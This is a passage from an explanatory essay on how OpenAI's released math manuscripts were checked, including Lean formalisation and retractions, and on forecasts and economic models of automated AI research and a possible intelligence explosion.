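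Software can do part of this work when somebody has translated a proof into Lean. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's repository, that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The rest still depended on human readers.

The first errors came to light within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. OpenAI said its own audit found the mistake, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts.

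Three of the 722 manuscripts have been withdrawn, but experts have not had time to examine every one closely, so the low number is weak evidence that the rest are correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

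Readers also have to decide which results matter. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and considered seven relevant; only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some texts were very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Michael Douglas of Harvard University was more positive, saying the release had begun a new era for mathematics.

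A Lean proof does not remove the need for readers either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not match the argument in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, so the result probably stands. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions it receives, but people still have to check that the definitions and the conclusion are the intended ones and that the written explanation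 matches the code.

OpenAI handled a later result more cautiously. In October it said its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework that underlies much of particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. When a model needs only days to find a proof, checking and understanding it can take up most of the project's time.

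However, checking is slow partly because of the systems' own limits. If 17 hours is typical, AI could formalise many of the remaining proofs fairly quickly, and clearer writing would save readers time. Similar improvements would not let software confirm that a drug works in patients.

### Forecasts for projects that take months

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its September report on its own researchers, set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target has no stated probability and covers only AI research. It assumes that agents will progress from well-defined tasks to projects whose direction people now choose. Recent trends in task length are compatible with the date. If METR's horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and continues to double every 3.6 months, it will reach about 22 working weeks by March 2028. Agents would still fail half the time on METR's kinds of task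 at that length, and they fail more often on the everyday work of OpenAI's researchers.

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is also about AI research. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. The paper mentions tentative extrapolations that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. It is mainly about what would happen if AI systems took over all the research needed to build their successors. Companies could then run copies equivalent to millions of researchers, while only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today.

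The calculation depends on a quantity *r*, the return to research effort. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, because each improvement in the AI researchers more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Below 1, the feedback loop weakens. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Dong's Chinese account of the paper, gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r*, based on past data from three areas of AI research. If AI research became fully automated and *r* stayed in that range, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

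Even AI research has parts that more researchers cannot easily speed up. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, identifies two limits. A fixed supply of computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of systems could take months. If a training run took three months and everything else took no time, a company that trained one generation after another could produce only four a year unless it shortened the runs. Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both limits.

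Economists describe this problem with the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well more of one resource makes up for a shortage of another. If the elasticity between researchers and computing power is at least 1, adding researchers can always raise output further. Below 1, output reaches a ceiling, as in Amdahl's law, which corresponds to an elasticity of one half. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, researchers seem able to substitute for computing power, but in a second model, which allows for the growing scale of the most advanced experiments, they seem unable to substitute well enough to avoid a ceiling. The data therefore do not show whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration.

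Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that research cannot be divided among unlimited numbers of workers. It therefore doubts the assumption in standard growth models that each doubling of the number of researchers is equally useful, however many there already are. The article still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but considers the usual argument about its timing incomplete.

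Narayanan and Kapoor predict much slower change, over decades, but their forecast is about the spread of AI through society, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They assume that institutions will continue to determine how quickly this happens. A company could build an automated AI researcher by 2028 without proving them wrong, because an AI laboratory can test most of its ideas on its own computers.

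Faster progress in AI also would not speed up other sciences to the same degree. In the 100-week project, a system that reasons ten times faster than people has already cut the reasoning to four weeks. A successor a hundred times faster than that would save almost all of those four weeks, but the experiments would still take 60 weeks. To save more time, it would have to find better experiments or faster ways of doing them, as Amodei expects in biology.
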